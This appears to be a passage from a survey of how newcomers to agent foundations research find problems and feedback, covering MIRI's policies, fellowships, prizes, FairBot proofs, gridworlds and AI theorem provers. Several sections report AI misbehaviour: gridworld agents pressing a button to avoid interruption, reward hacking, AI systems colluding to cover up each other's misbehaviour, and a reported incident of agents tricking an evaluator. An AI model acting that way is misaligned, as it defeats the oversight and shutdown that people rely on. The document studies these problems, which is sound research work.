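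The policy soon affected a problem on the 2014 list, the original version of the tiling problem, which is about trusting a successor. Soares mentioned that he had "stumbled across" a solution and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", since he was not spending much time writing papers. A student who had picked that problem now knew that someone had an answer but could not read it, check it or build on it.

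Readers raised similar concerns under *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), a forum post linking to the announcement. The commenter TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on related topics, said it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's hidden insights, though he understood the reasons for the policy. Ben Pace thought the policy was a very bad strategy for building a research field, but a sensible one for an institute that cared only about its own progress. Donald Hobson pointed out that Soares had not considered trainees, who might join MIRI in five years and would want to learn the subject before then. He suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident they were safe, because dedicated readers would study even scraps.

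MIRI still published some of its work. The same newsletter linked to several new posts on decision theory, and Demski was still improving *Embedded Agency* almost two years later. By then a newcomer could read a better explanation of the open questions than any available in 2018, but could not tell from public material which ones someone at MIRI had already answered.

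## Study guides, exercises, fellowships and prizes

After reading *Embedded Agency*, newcomers still needed something to work on and someone to check their work. MIRI's official route began with a reading list. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares first recommended textbooks on set theory, logic, computability and probability, often naming the chapters to read. Students would then choose one topic, such as decision theory or logical uncertainty, and study it in depth. He told them to skip anything they already knew and to switch topics if one didn't interest them.

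Soares introduced the decision theory problem with a short program. A "universe" program contains an "agent" program, which can return One, Two or Three. The universe turns these into the outcomes Lo, Med and Hi, in that order. The agent wants Hi, but its code contains the mistaken belief that Two leads to Hi, so it returns Two and gets Med. The puzzle is to say which action is the best one available to the agent. Three seems to be the best because it leads to Hi, but the agent's code always returns Two, so this is the same problem of logical counterfactuals as in the 2014 agenda. A programmer can understand the puzzle in a few minutes but still has no test for a proposed solution.

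The guide suggested two ways to go further. Students could attend a MIRI workshop, but places were limited and the wait between workshops was often long. Or they could go to the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website where researchers posted unfinished work, "note the open problems people are working on, and solve one", then post a link to the result. They could also ask MIRI for comments through an online form, but Soares did not say how long a reply would take.

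The forum was a poor place for beginners to look for a problem. Soares said it was mainly for researchers who were "already on the same page" and warned that posts could be "quite opaque". His reading list was supposed to help with that, but MIRI barely updated it after 2015. A note from March 2019 directed readers to newer material and said that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had replaced the old forum. A second note, from June 2022, repeated that the reading list was out of date. The list still said that no formal theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty existed, although MIRI's researchers had published logical induction six years earlier.

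### Thirty exercises and an open problem

The 2019 note recommended Scott Garrabrant's exercises on fixed points to people who wanted problems to work through. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function leaves unchanged. When people asked Garrabrant what mathematics they needed, he advised them to learn enough to understand all the theorems about fixed points. His 2018 sequence *Fixed Points* contains about thirty exercises, followed by examples of research that uses them.

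*Topological Fixed Point Exercises*, by Garrabrant and Eisenstat, begins with a path of n edges. Each end of the path and each point where edges meet is either blue or green, with the left end blue and the right end green. The student has to show that an odd number of edges have one blue end and one green end.

She can do this by imagining a walk along the path from left to right. The colour changes exactly when she crosses a two-coloured edge. After an even number of changes she would be back on blue, but she finishes on green, so the number of two-coloured edges is odd and there must be at least one.

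The second exercise is about the intermediate value theorem. Suppose a continuous function f is negative at 0 and positive at 1. The student has to prove that it equals zero somewhere in between, and she can use the path to do it:

1. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n equal pieces. Colour a dividing point blue if f is negative there and green if it is not.
2. By the first exercise, some piece has one blue end and one green end.
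3. Repeat this for larger and larger n. The result is an endless list of blue points, each within 1/n of a green one.
4. A standard theorem, which the exercise supplies, guarantees that some of these blue points close in on a single point x. Their green partners close in on x too.
5. Since f is continuous, f(x) is a limit of negative numbers, so it can't be positive. It is also a limit of numbers that are not negative, so it can't be negative. Therefore f(x) = 0.

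One more step gives a fixed point theorem. If g is continuous and sends every number from 0 to 1 to a number in that range, then x − g(x) is at most zero at x = 0 and at least zero at x = 1. It must therefore equal zero for some x in the range, which means g(x) = x.

A student who has done this can see why logical induction requires traders' orders to change continuously with the prices. Because there are many statements to price at once, the argument needs a version of the theorem for many dimensions. She has also seen that such proofs show a fixed point exists without giving a way to find it, which is why *Fixed Point Discussion* describes theorems of this kind as not constructive.

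The feedback is about as good as in any mathematics course. The student knows what to prove, can check most steps herself, and can compare her proof with other people's in the comments, where solutions are hidden until a reader reveals them. But the exercises train her in the mathematics, not in choosing problems, and Garrabrant said they were not directly connected to AI safety.

The sequence also includes a formal open problem in decision theory. Suppose every agent in some collection reacts to each agent it meets with a number between 0 and 1, such as its probability of cooperating. The problem is, roughly, whether a collection can contain an agent for every continuous way of reacting to its members. The question is precise and comes with a stated reason for asking it, which makes it unusually clear for the field, but it is far harder than the exercises. Another post in the sequence answers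 a similar question about computable agents but leaves the original open.

### Asking your own questions

MIRI also supported local research groups called MIRIx, and in 2019 Demski posted advice for them, MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide*. The guide compares the alignment problem to a 16,000-pound iron cube. Lifting it would take about 150 people, but only about ten can fit around it. Local groups were meant to let more people work on the problem without MIRI deciding what everyone should think about.

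The guide therefore suggests that newcomers ask "What are my questions in this field?" instead of looking for the field's open questions, and it does not provide a list of problems. In the suggested procedure, a group writes down whatever confuses its members and picks the question that interests them most. If nobody has a question, they assume they know how to solve the whole problem and explain the solution until they get stuck. They then make their claims more exact until each one is definitely true or false, and look for the simplest case that still confuses them.

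In a typical meeting, people split up to discuss different questions for 45 minutes and then report back. One person explains an idea, and another tries to restate it, thinks of at least two things it could mean, and asks questions to find out which one the speaker meant. The listener should start looking for fatal flaws only once the idea is clear.

This gives newcomers feedback within minutes, but mainly on whether they have understood each other. MIRI told them to judge their progress by their own taste, because progress "seems very difficult if you try to measure yourself by objective external metrics". That may be good advice for people with good taste, but beginners cannot easily tell whether they have it, and the others in their group may be beginners too.

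### How Alex Altair chose his problems

Alex Altair's work is an example of following this kind of advice. He started working independently on agent foundations at the beginning of 2022. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair (2023) put himself at about the stage of someone starting a PhD, but without an advisor or teammates. His instinct was to learn all of mathematics first, but then he would never have started on research. So he worked on problems, and studied a new area only after he had wished several times that he knew it.

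He kept a changing list of problems that he could plausibly solve with the mathematics he knew and whose solutions could plausibly reduce the risks from AI. Several were about optimisation, which he described informally as steering a system into a smaller set of possible states. He asked whether he could define optimisation exactly, measure how much of it is happening, or tell whether a machine-learning system contains an optimiser. He also wanted to prove that anything that optimises successfully in many different worlds must build a model of the world it is in.

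Altair left out decision theory, partly because MIRI had already covered it well and partly because it had never interested him much. He didn't plan any experiments either, because he didn't believe running one then would advance his research, so he thought it would only be for show.

Instead, he tested ideas on a list of examples including a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap, biological evolution and humans. A bottle cap keeps water within a small region, so a definition based only on how few states the system ends up in might count the cap as an optimiser. This kind of check can expose a bad definition in an afternoon but, like the test cases for the 2014 problems, can't establish that a definition is right.

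Altair (2025), in *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, wrote that after three years he had not produced a result. He had expected even small results to take years, but thought he should have something that could make a coherent paper by the end of his third year, and hoped for a substantial body of results by the end of his sixth. He suspected that someone else could have turned his group's material into papers, but thought most of those papers would have wasted readers' time.

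He was also unsure how good he was at research. He had received funding, and several people had chosen to spend a lot of time in his groups, but he had seen other people repeatedly get both when he thought they were clearly not a good use of the money or time. His lack of results isn't conclusive either, because he might have chosen problems that were too hard or too vague, or simply needed longer.

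### Fellowships and a five-week sprint

By then Altair was also running Dovetail, whose fellowships give newcomers more help than he got. Fellows get paid, work on a project connected to the group's agenda, and meet regularly with its leaders. The Moonshot Alignment Program in 2025 was shorter and much larger. The table compares it with Dovetail's first two fellowships.

| Programme | Time | Participants | What came out of it |
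|---|---|---|---|
| Dovetail, 2024–25 | About three months, then extended by four | 4 fellows: 3 chosen from 14 applicants, and 1 from Altair's earlier AI Safety Camp project | Four explanatory posts, two with small original results and two opinion pieces, all from the first three months |
| Moonshot, 2025 | Five weeks, at least 10 hours a week | About 15, from 298 sign-ups | No research results in the organiser's retrospective |
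| Dovetail, winter 2025–26 | 10 weeks, with some places extended to a year | At least seven fellows | Talks by five fellows in January and February 2026 |

The first Dovetail fellows earned $25 an hour and had worked about 1,000 hours in total by mid-February 2025. Altair found that newcomers took about three months to get up to speed, which was as long as the original fellowship lasted. He encouraged them to write explanations of existing research because this showed them where their understanding stopped. He let the four fellows choose different projects, and later regretted it somewhat because they collaborated less and he could not follow everyone's work well enough to help much.

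For the next round, Dovetail (2025) had a grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and offered fellows pay at a rate of £36,000 a year. Before getting a place, applicants spent six to ten hours on a project proposal, for which they received £200, and then discussed it in an hour-long interview, which gave them unusually quick feedback on their choice of problem. Fellows had to finish with a write-up, although the organisers expected real results to take longer than ten weeks.

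Some of Dovetail's suggested projects were much clearer than others. One was to extend a theorem in a paper on information theory from a single time step to several. The fellow would know what to prove, and a mathematician outside AI could check the proof. Another was to "make progress on formalizing the fragility of value", where the fellow would first have to decide what counted as progress.

A third suggestion started from a theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues. They had proved that a policy that achieves every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its environment. Dovetail wanted someone to reach the same conclusion from a more plausible set of goals. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists a January 2026 talk by Santiago Cifuentes, who had joined in November, on a different extension of the theorem. His version covers agents that act partly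 at random and environments they can only partly observe. This is only one case, but it suggests that a newcomer can get a result in a few months by starting from a theorem somebody else has already proved.

Moonshot's organiser had a more ambitious aim. *Directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks* invited anyone to apply, and promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants and the first 100 teams to submit a proposal. Demski was one of the mentors. Applicants would take a timed test of 15 multiple-choice questions and form teams, and senior researchers would vote on the teams' posters at the end.

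Participants in the Moonshot Alignment Program's theory track could start from any of five fundamental problems in agent foundations. The organisers asked them for simple, robust mathematical definitions of ideas such as wanting, agency, learning and preference. The definitions had to work for agents that have limited computing power and are part of their environment, and had to describe something that could realistically exist in a human brain. This task was at least as hard as the 2014 agenda, and participants had five weeks to work on it part-time. An applied track asked people to turn existing theories into working programs because, according to the organisers, most of the theoretical work "remains unimplemented and untested".

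The programme started two weeks late. According to *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, only the organiser had both the skills and the free time to give applicants useful feedback. The research guides were also much harder to write than expected, even for more technical members of the team, because they first had to do a lot of reading and mathematics.

The organiser admits that most of this was a failure of planning. But the trouble with the guides also suggests that agent foundations was hard to explain to newcomers, since the organiser had interviewed many researchers in the field and still struggled to produce an introduction. The plan for next time was to start with a reading list and existing exercises, much as MIRI had done ten years earlier.

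Newcomers' other options in 2026 included AFFINE's seminar and the agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon. In *Research Fellowship (2026)*, Dovetail advertised another ten-week fellowship, for UK residents who could start by June. The pay was the same as before, and fellows could finish with a write-up or a talk.

### Prizes

A prize is a good test of how clear a problem is because the people offering it have to state in advance what they will pay for. In 2016 MIRI told Open Philanthropy that it would like to put $5 million into prizes for open technical questions in AI safety, but only after it had enough money for an annual budget of $3 million to $4 million and two years of reserves. Its budget at the time was about $2 million.

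The prizes researchers did offer were much smaller. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical alignment research, offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two self-contained questions about algorithms. It received several useful entries but no complete answer.

In April 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell offered $500 for a proof about natural latents. Their theory is meant to explain when two minds with different models of the world can still translate each other's concepts. A latent Λ is something that explains the connection between two observations, X₁ and X₂. It is "natural", with error at most ε, if

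I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε, I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε,

where I(A; B | C) measures how much A would still tell you about B if you already knew C. The first condition requires that, once you know the latent, neither observation tells you much about the other. The other two require that each observation alone tells you nearly as much about the latent as both together.

For example, suppose somebody picks one of 32 coins with different biases and tosses it 200 times, then another 200 times. The coin's bias is roughly a natural latent for the two sets of tosses, but 200 tosses are not enough to identify it exactly. In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell preferred the stricter kind of latent, whose value can be determined almost completely from either observation alone.

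Either set of tosses will usually reveal that the coin favours heads. But keeping only that fact violates the first condition, because 190 heads in the first set would still lead you to expect more heads in the second. The conjecture was that whenever there is a natural latent with error ε, there is also one of the stricter kind whose error is at most a small multiple of ε.

The terms were fairly exact. Wentworth and Lorell would accept a multiple of 2 or 3 and use their judgement for much larger ones. The bound had to hold for every size of ε, and the proof needed about the same rigour as their own posts. They might pay part of the money for a counterexample. They also answered readers' questions, including one from someone who had worked through the coin example and got one condition wrong.

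In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that they had found a proof, with a multiple of 9, and claimed their own bounty. Alfred Harwood, who leads Dovetail with Altair, and Jeremy Gillen had been about to try for the prize, but decided to study the proof instead for practice with the subject. Harwood and Gillen recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days confirming it. Lorell helped them strengthen their counterexamples, and he and Wentworth withdrew their claim to the money.

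Harwood and Gillen then worked on the conjecture part-time. They nearly proved it for one special case, in which each observation has two equally likely values, but found no promising approach to the rest. They thought an automated theorem prover might solve it within a year or two.

In August 2026 Lorell published a computer-checked proof that he had produced with AI models in about a month. It gives a multiple of 1,771 for the sum of the errors. Readers using AI models soon reduced this to 96. Nobody outside the pair seems to have collected the $500.

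The bounty let people who had not invented the theory find a mistake in its inventors' work and later improve on their result. But people disagreed about how much the result mattered. When Wentworth and Lorell announced their first proof, they expected it to be the foundation for nearly all their later work on natural latents. A year later, a reader using AI models to extend the finished theorem called it a fun challenge, but not particularly important compared with much of the other work on the agenda.

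## Toy worlds, experiments and proof checkers as sources of feedback

Newcomers who could not get a researcher's time could still find out whether an idea worked by proving something about a small model, running a program in a simulated world, or testing a trained AI system. The clearest early success came from proofs about the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, players who both cooperate get 2 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3.

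Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that play the game after reading each other's source code. Economists and computer scientists already knew of one such program, CliqueBot, which cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 2 each, and no opponent can exploit a CliqueBot. But as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other defect. Simulating the opponent also fails if the opponent does the same, because each simulation starts another and neither program finishes.

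### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also be used to reason about programs. If these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, since each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, which also explains why the agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the $5. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". As before, □A means that A has a proof.

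1. Suppose A has a proof. FairBot 2 finds it and cooperates, so B is true. In symbols, □A → B.
2. In the same way, □B → A.
3. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each half. So if "A and B" has a proof, both programs cooperate, and "A and B" is true.
4. Peano arithmetic can prove the statement in step 3.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic also proves "A and B". Both FairBots find the proofs they need, and both cooperate.

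Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft. The argument doesn't depend on the two programs being the same, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages, and even for some that use different axioms.

Mutual defection would have been just as consistent. The FairBots cooperate because they need a proof to cooperate but not to defect. CupodBot follows the opposite rule and cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. When two CupodBots meet, the same argument with the actions swapped makes both of them defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, confirm this for versions that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is high enough. A student who expected CupodBots to cooperate because their rule sounds more generous would be wrong,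 and she could find that out in an afternoon.

### PrudentBot, and working out the results by hand

FairBot's one weakness is that it gets 2 against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot would cooperate with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and no opponent can exploit it.

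Nobody can run these programs exactly as described, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends. But their actions depend only on which statements about other actions have proofs, and the logic of provability gives a mechanical procedure for working those actions out. The student works in rounds. In each round, she treats a statement as provable if it was true in every earlier round. Everything counts as provable in round 0, because no rounds come before it. She continues until the actions stop changing, and those final actions are the ones the programs would take.

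In its second test, PrudentBot may also assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. She therefore leaves out round 0 of the procedure when she checks that test.

| Action | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
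| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The second row shows why PrudentBot needs the extra assumption. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that no such proof exists without also proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed it cannot do. If round 0 counted, PrudentBot would defect against FairBot because FairBot "cooperates" with DefectBot in that round. It would defect against copies of itself for the same reason.

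This is unusually good feedback. The student can invent a program of this kind, work out how it does against the others, and check her answer with software that two of the paper's co-authors put online, without having to ask anyone what the answer means.

### What a win leaves open

A student can't tell from a program's results whether it is the best one. Barasz and colleagues looked for a meaningful sense in which one of these programs could be optimal and ran into several separate obstacles. One is that for any program, somebody can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with everyone else, so a program's score depends on which other programs are playing. They still proved some general facts. For example, a program of this kind that never checks how its opponent treats third parties cannot cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot.

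A practical FairBot has to stop searching for a proof at some point. Critch proved that FairBots with a limit on proof length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026), an invitation to mathematicians, lists how high the limit must be as an open problem. If no computer could reach that limit, the theorem would be useless to an engineer.

One rival design is a program that simulates its opponent but, with some small probability, cooperates without simulating. If that probability is 5%, a chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average instead of continuing forever. According to Levine, supporters of simulation consider it more robust than Löb's theorem and "less mind-bending". *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) collects several designs that each cooperate with copies of themselves and examines how well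 different designs cooperate with one another.

Whether mutual cooperation is a good outcome also depends on which agents are cooperating. Barasz and colleagues treated it as good. For Duclaux and colleagues, it represents collusion, such as one AI system covering up another's misbehaviour instead of reporting it. The theorem about FairBot is the same in both cases, and no proof can settle whether an engineer should want her systems to satisfy it.

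### Botworld and the gridworlds

The FairBot results concern one game, but in 2014 Soares and Fallenstein released Botworld, a simulated world in which researchers could set up many different problems for an embedded agent. MIRI's *Botworld* page describes it as a cellular automaton, which is a grid that changes in steps according to fixed rules. Each robot's program runs on a simple machine inside the grid, whereas AIXI sits outside its environment. Other robots can analyse the program, and a robot can modify itself by building a different successor.

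Readers were not sure what to do with Botworld. *Exploring Botworld*, a follow-up post by one of the designers, begins with this confusion and attributes it to a failure of communication. Botworld was a tool for reasoning about theories of AI, and MIRI planned to describe how complex agents would deal with simple games in it. It was not meant for programming competitions, although one reader suggested that MIRI hold one with prizes to attract skilled programmers.

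A competition would have given newcomers a score, but they probably couldn't have learned much about the theory from it. The agents in the theory search for proofs or consider every possible program, so they are far too slow to run. Even a modest robot that reasons about Botworld needs a description of Botworld's laws in the robot's own very simple programming language, and the designers acknowledged that writing this description was not trivial. *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, a later comparison of such worlds, calls Botworld useful but "pretty complex". It finds Conway's Game of Life, a much simpler cellular automaton, too verbose for writing dilemmas by hand.

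*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced test environments with the score that Botworld lacked. They are small grids for agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, and each illustrates a safety problem, such as side effects or agents that interfere with their own off switch. Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, also gave every grid a performance function, a second score that the agent never sees, which measures whether it behaved as intended. They tested two then-recent learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, and neither solved the problems satisfactorily.

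*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives scores for some of these grids. In one, the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing it straight down earns a reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, because the agent cannot undo the move. Taking a detour to push the box sideways earns 43 on both. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore push the box down.

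In another grid, the direct route to the goal takes 8 moves and earns a reward of 42, but it crosses a tile that freezes the agent in half of all runs. A longer route takes 12 moves and earns 38, but it lets the agent press a button that disables the tile. A frozen agent never reaches the goal, so an agent that maximizes only its average reward presses the button.

This test is much narrower than the 2015 conditions for a shutdown button. It checks whether an agent prevents one kind of interruption, but not whether the agent would cause an interruption or build a helper that ignores the shutdown button. An agent could also pass by learning to avoid the particular button in this test, without learning to accept being switched off in general.

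More fundamentally, the gridworlds could not serve as a benchmark for agent foundations because whoever writes the hidden score has to decide what counts as safe behaviour. That is easy on a small grid, but for a problem like low impact, working out the definition is most of the research. A student who already had a definition could use the gridworlds to compare training methods, but they would not help her find one.

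### Experiments on trained models

Researchers have since returned to the gridworlds with language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes one in which an agent should water tomatoes but can use a bucket to make them all look watered. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications* describes the layouts and rules of five of the grids to a model in text, without mentioning what is dangerous. One grid contains whisky that makes the agent's later moves random, but the description calls it only an "item" worth 5 points. The model has to work out the danger from experience, including one-bit warnings. The study also hides each problem in a realistic task, such as migrating a database or reviewing documents for compliance.

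These experiments measure whether a model behaves safely, while others are closer to the theoretical questions. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. People who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. Causal decision theory still recommends taking both, because your choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because that choice is evidence that the box contains $1 million.

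In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, which tests language models on problems like this. Some of the questions have answers that every decision theorist accepts, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case. Others ask what the model would do in cases where experts disagree. More capable models tended to give the evidential answer, and models' attitudes were fairly consistent across different kinds of question.

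A student can run such a test in an hour. Scores on the questions with agreed answers show whether a model understands the theories, but answers to the attitude questions only describe the model and are not evidence about which theory is right. The link between capability and the evidential answer might mean that better reasoners come to prefer that answer, or it might come from something else that capable models share, such as their training.

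*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley and colleagues, 2024) tested a proposal about shutdown by training simple agents to collect coins on a grid, where a button could delay the end of a run. Within a series of runs, an agent earned less each time it repeated the same run length. This was meant to produce agents that collect coins well however long they have, but have no preference between shorter and longer runs, and so no reason to give anything up for more time. The agents learned to behave this way.

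The experiment tested whether the reward function does what its designers intended, and the method could have failed. It is weaker evidence about the shutdown problem itself, because the agents were too simple to invent a way of manipulating anyone. The experiment therefore could not show whether a more capable agent with the same training would find one.

### From a theorem to an experiment

Some theorems include a procedure for testing a system. Levine explains one by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that predates the result behind Dovetail's fellowship project. Richens and Everitt proved, roughly, that if an agent makes good decisions across a wide range of changes to its environment, an observer can recover a causal model of that environment from the agent's behaviour. Such an agent needs to know how its surroundings work. A thermostat lacks this knowledge, so if someone connects its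 output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will make a cold room colder.

Levine illustrates the procedure with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments. Suppose treatment A cures 90% of patients with some hidden trait and 30% of the rest, while treatment B cures 60% of everyone. If a fraction α of patients have the trait, A cures 0.3 + 0.6α of them on average, so a well-informed agent switches from B to A when α passes 0.5. If an experimenter varies α and sees an agent switch at 0.75, the agent must have different estimates. If it is right about A, it must believe that B cures 75% of patients. Each switching point gives one equation, and enough of these equations determine the agent's model.

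The theorem assumes that the experimenter knows the agent's goal, can change the environment at will, and can ask unlimited questions and get exact answers. It also doesn't establish whether the agent stores such a model anywhere. Levine asks for a version that works with a limited number of noisy observations, and suggests starting with environments with only two variables. A student could work on this problem without first deciding what an agent is.

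### Whether such tests bear on the theory

Experimenters can reasonably argue that their results matter to agent foundations, because AI agents now face some of the situations that the theory describes, such as dealing with near copies of themselves. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on a 2026 hacking incident in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents reportedly ended their own runs so that others could get information, which looks irrational for an individual agent. A theory of when similar programs cooperate ought to help explain this behavior.

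Duclaux and colleagues studied how much agents need to know about each other before they cooperate. Their simulations used eight simple programs, each with only partial information about its opponent, and successful programs became more common over time. In one setting, when a program's information removed 47% of its uncertainty about its opponent, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. If real systems behaved like this, developers could discourage collusion by limiting what their agents learn about one another.

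The reply is that today's models are not the idealised agents in the theory. FairBot acts on a proof about its opponent's code, but a language model is a huge neural network, and nobody can prove much about what it will do. Duclaux and colleagues say much remains to be done before their theory applies to realistic settings. The 48% threshold also depends on how cautious the programs are and how the researchers measured information, so it is not a forecast about language models. In 2017 Daniel Dewey published similar doubts about whether MIRI's theory would apply to real systems.

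How much an experiment matters depends on what the theory claims. FairBot's cooperation is a mathematical fact, so a chatbot that defects against its copy does not refute it. But a claim that capable systems will tend to resist shutdown, or that they must build models of their surroundings, is partly about systems that people can train and test. If a student finds that such a claim fails in current models, its supporters should explain why stronger systems would be different. They may have a good explanation, such as that current models are too weak to infer that staying on would help them, but without one the claim loses some support.

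### AI provers

In 2026, getting proofs became much faster. AI systems can write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. In May, Chaudhuri and colleagues reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) that their best system had solved 9 of 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, at a few hundred dollars each. In October, OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 63% were full solutions, and that each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average.

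The most famous result came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes frontier AI systems as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. In 2015, a MIRI researcher explaining logical uncertainty to a student used the Riemann hypothesis as the example of something nobody knew.

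The new tools have already produced results in agent foundations. Lorell's proof about natural latents is one, and Duclaux and colleagues have several about program cooperation. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had listed open problems on that subject in 2022. One was what happens when CupodBot meets DupocBot, which is FairBot with a limit on the length of its proofs. The solution takes only a few steps:

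1. Take the source code of DupocBot and swap "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere. The result is CupodBot.
2. Duclaux and colleagues use axioms that treat the two actions symmetrically, so swapping the actions in a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
3. The two programs' searches therefore succeed or fail together, and they take opposite actions against each other.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It must therefore be the one that defects, and CupodBot cooperates.

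They settled the question for their own proof system, which has this symmetry built in. They also showed that an example in the 2022 paper was wrong, an error that a reader checking it informally could easily miss.

The full formalisation has about 159,000 lines of Lean and took about two months. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it, while the researchers chose the definitions, the statements and the overall structure. A newcomer doesn't have to trust the agents, because the checker accepts only valid proofs, but she still has to read the ten definitions at the base of the project and decide whether they describe the programs she cares about. A. M. Berns has separately formalised the original 2014 programs, with no limit on proof length, in a library named "Formalized agent foundations".

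Some matches remain undecided, but a student can see exactly which question she would have to answer to settle them. For example, CupodTrollBot defects against CupodBot and cooperates with all other bots. Against DupocBot, it searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, doesn't find one, and cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, within its own length limit, that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. That requires a short proof that another search of the same length failed, and logicians do not know whether such proofs are always short enough.

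### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (November 2026), Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn that a Lean certificate does not show "that the statement means what you think it means". OpenAI released 372 results, 42% of them with a complete certificate. When Leech and colleagues wrote four days later, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

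This problem is manageable in most of mathematics because experts already agree on what the original statement means, but agent foundations often lacks such a statement. The 2015 shutdown paper proved a correct theorem about a formal stand-in for manipulation, yet the agent with the mechanical arm still manipulated its button. A proof checker would have accepted the theorem, so someone still had to think of the arm example to show that the stand-in didn't rule out manipulation.

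Mathematicians have a related disagreement about their own subject. In a declaration that Tao published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields Medal winners said that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could harm the process by which people develop new ideas. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that ideas about what counts as understanding have always changed. He wrote that it may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, but that the same is true of some human proofs.

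Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, was more enthusiastic about OpenAI's release. He expects people to find many uses for the new ideas if mathematicians come to understand them, though he adds that people could also leave the understanding to AI. The medallists' point seems especially strong for agent foundations, because deconfusion aims at better concepts and a bare "true" or "false" may not supply any. But quick answers can still help someone looking for concepts. If she can use a machine to find out the same day that her definition has an absurd consequence, she can discard it instead of defending it for a year.

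The cost of such help varies widely. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes how the AI safety startup Resolution formalised a difficult piece of geometry for use in learning theory, a neighbouring subject. The work took about a week, produced about 600,000 lines of Lean and cost an estimated $135,000. The researcher first developed a 112-page plan with AI agents, following the existing literature closely. A newcomer with an original definition would have no such literature to follow, and few students could afford such a project.

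Levine's open problem about FairBot takes fewer resources to start on. The problem is to find how much longer a proof can become when someone applies Löb's theorem. The suggested first computation is to take two small programs and a weak proof system, and record the lowest limit on proof length at which the programs cooperate. A student could begin with a laptop and would know when she had finished. She would still have to decide what a limit measured on two tiny programs implies about larger ones.

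## The 2016 expert review and what it says about judging results

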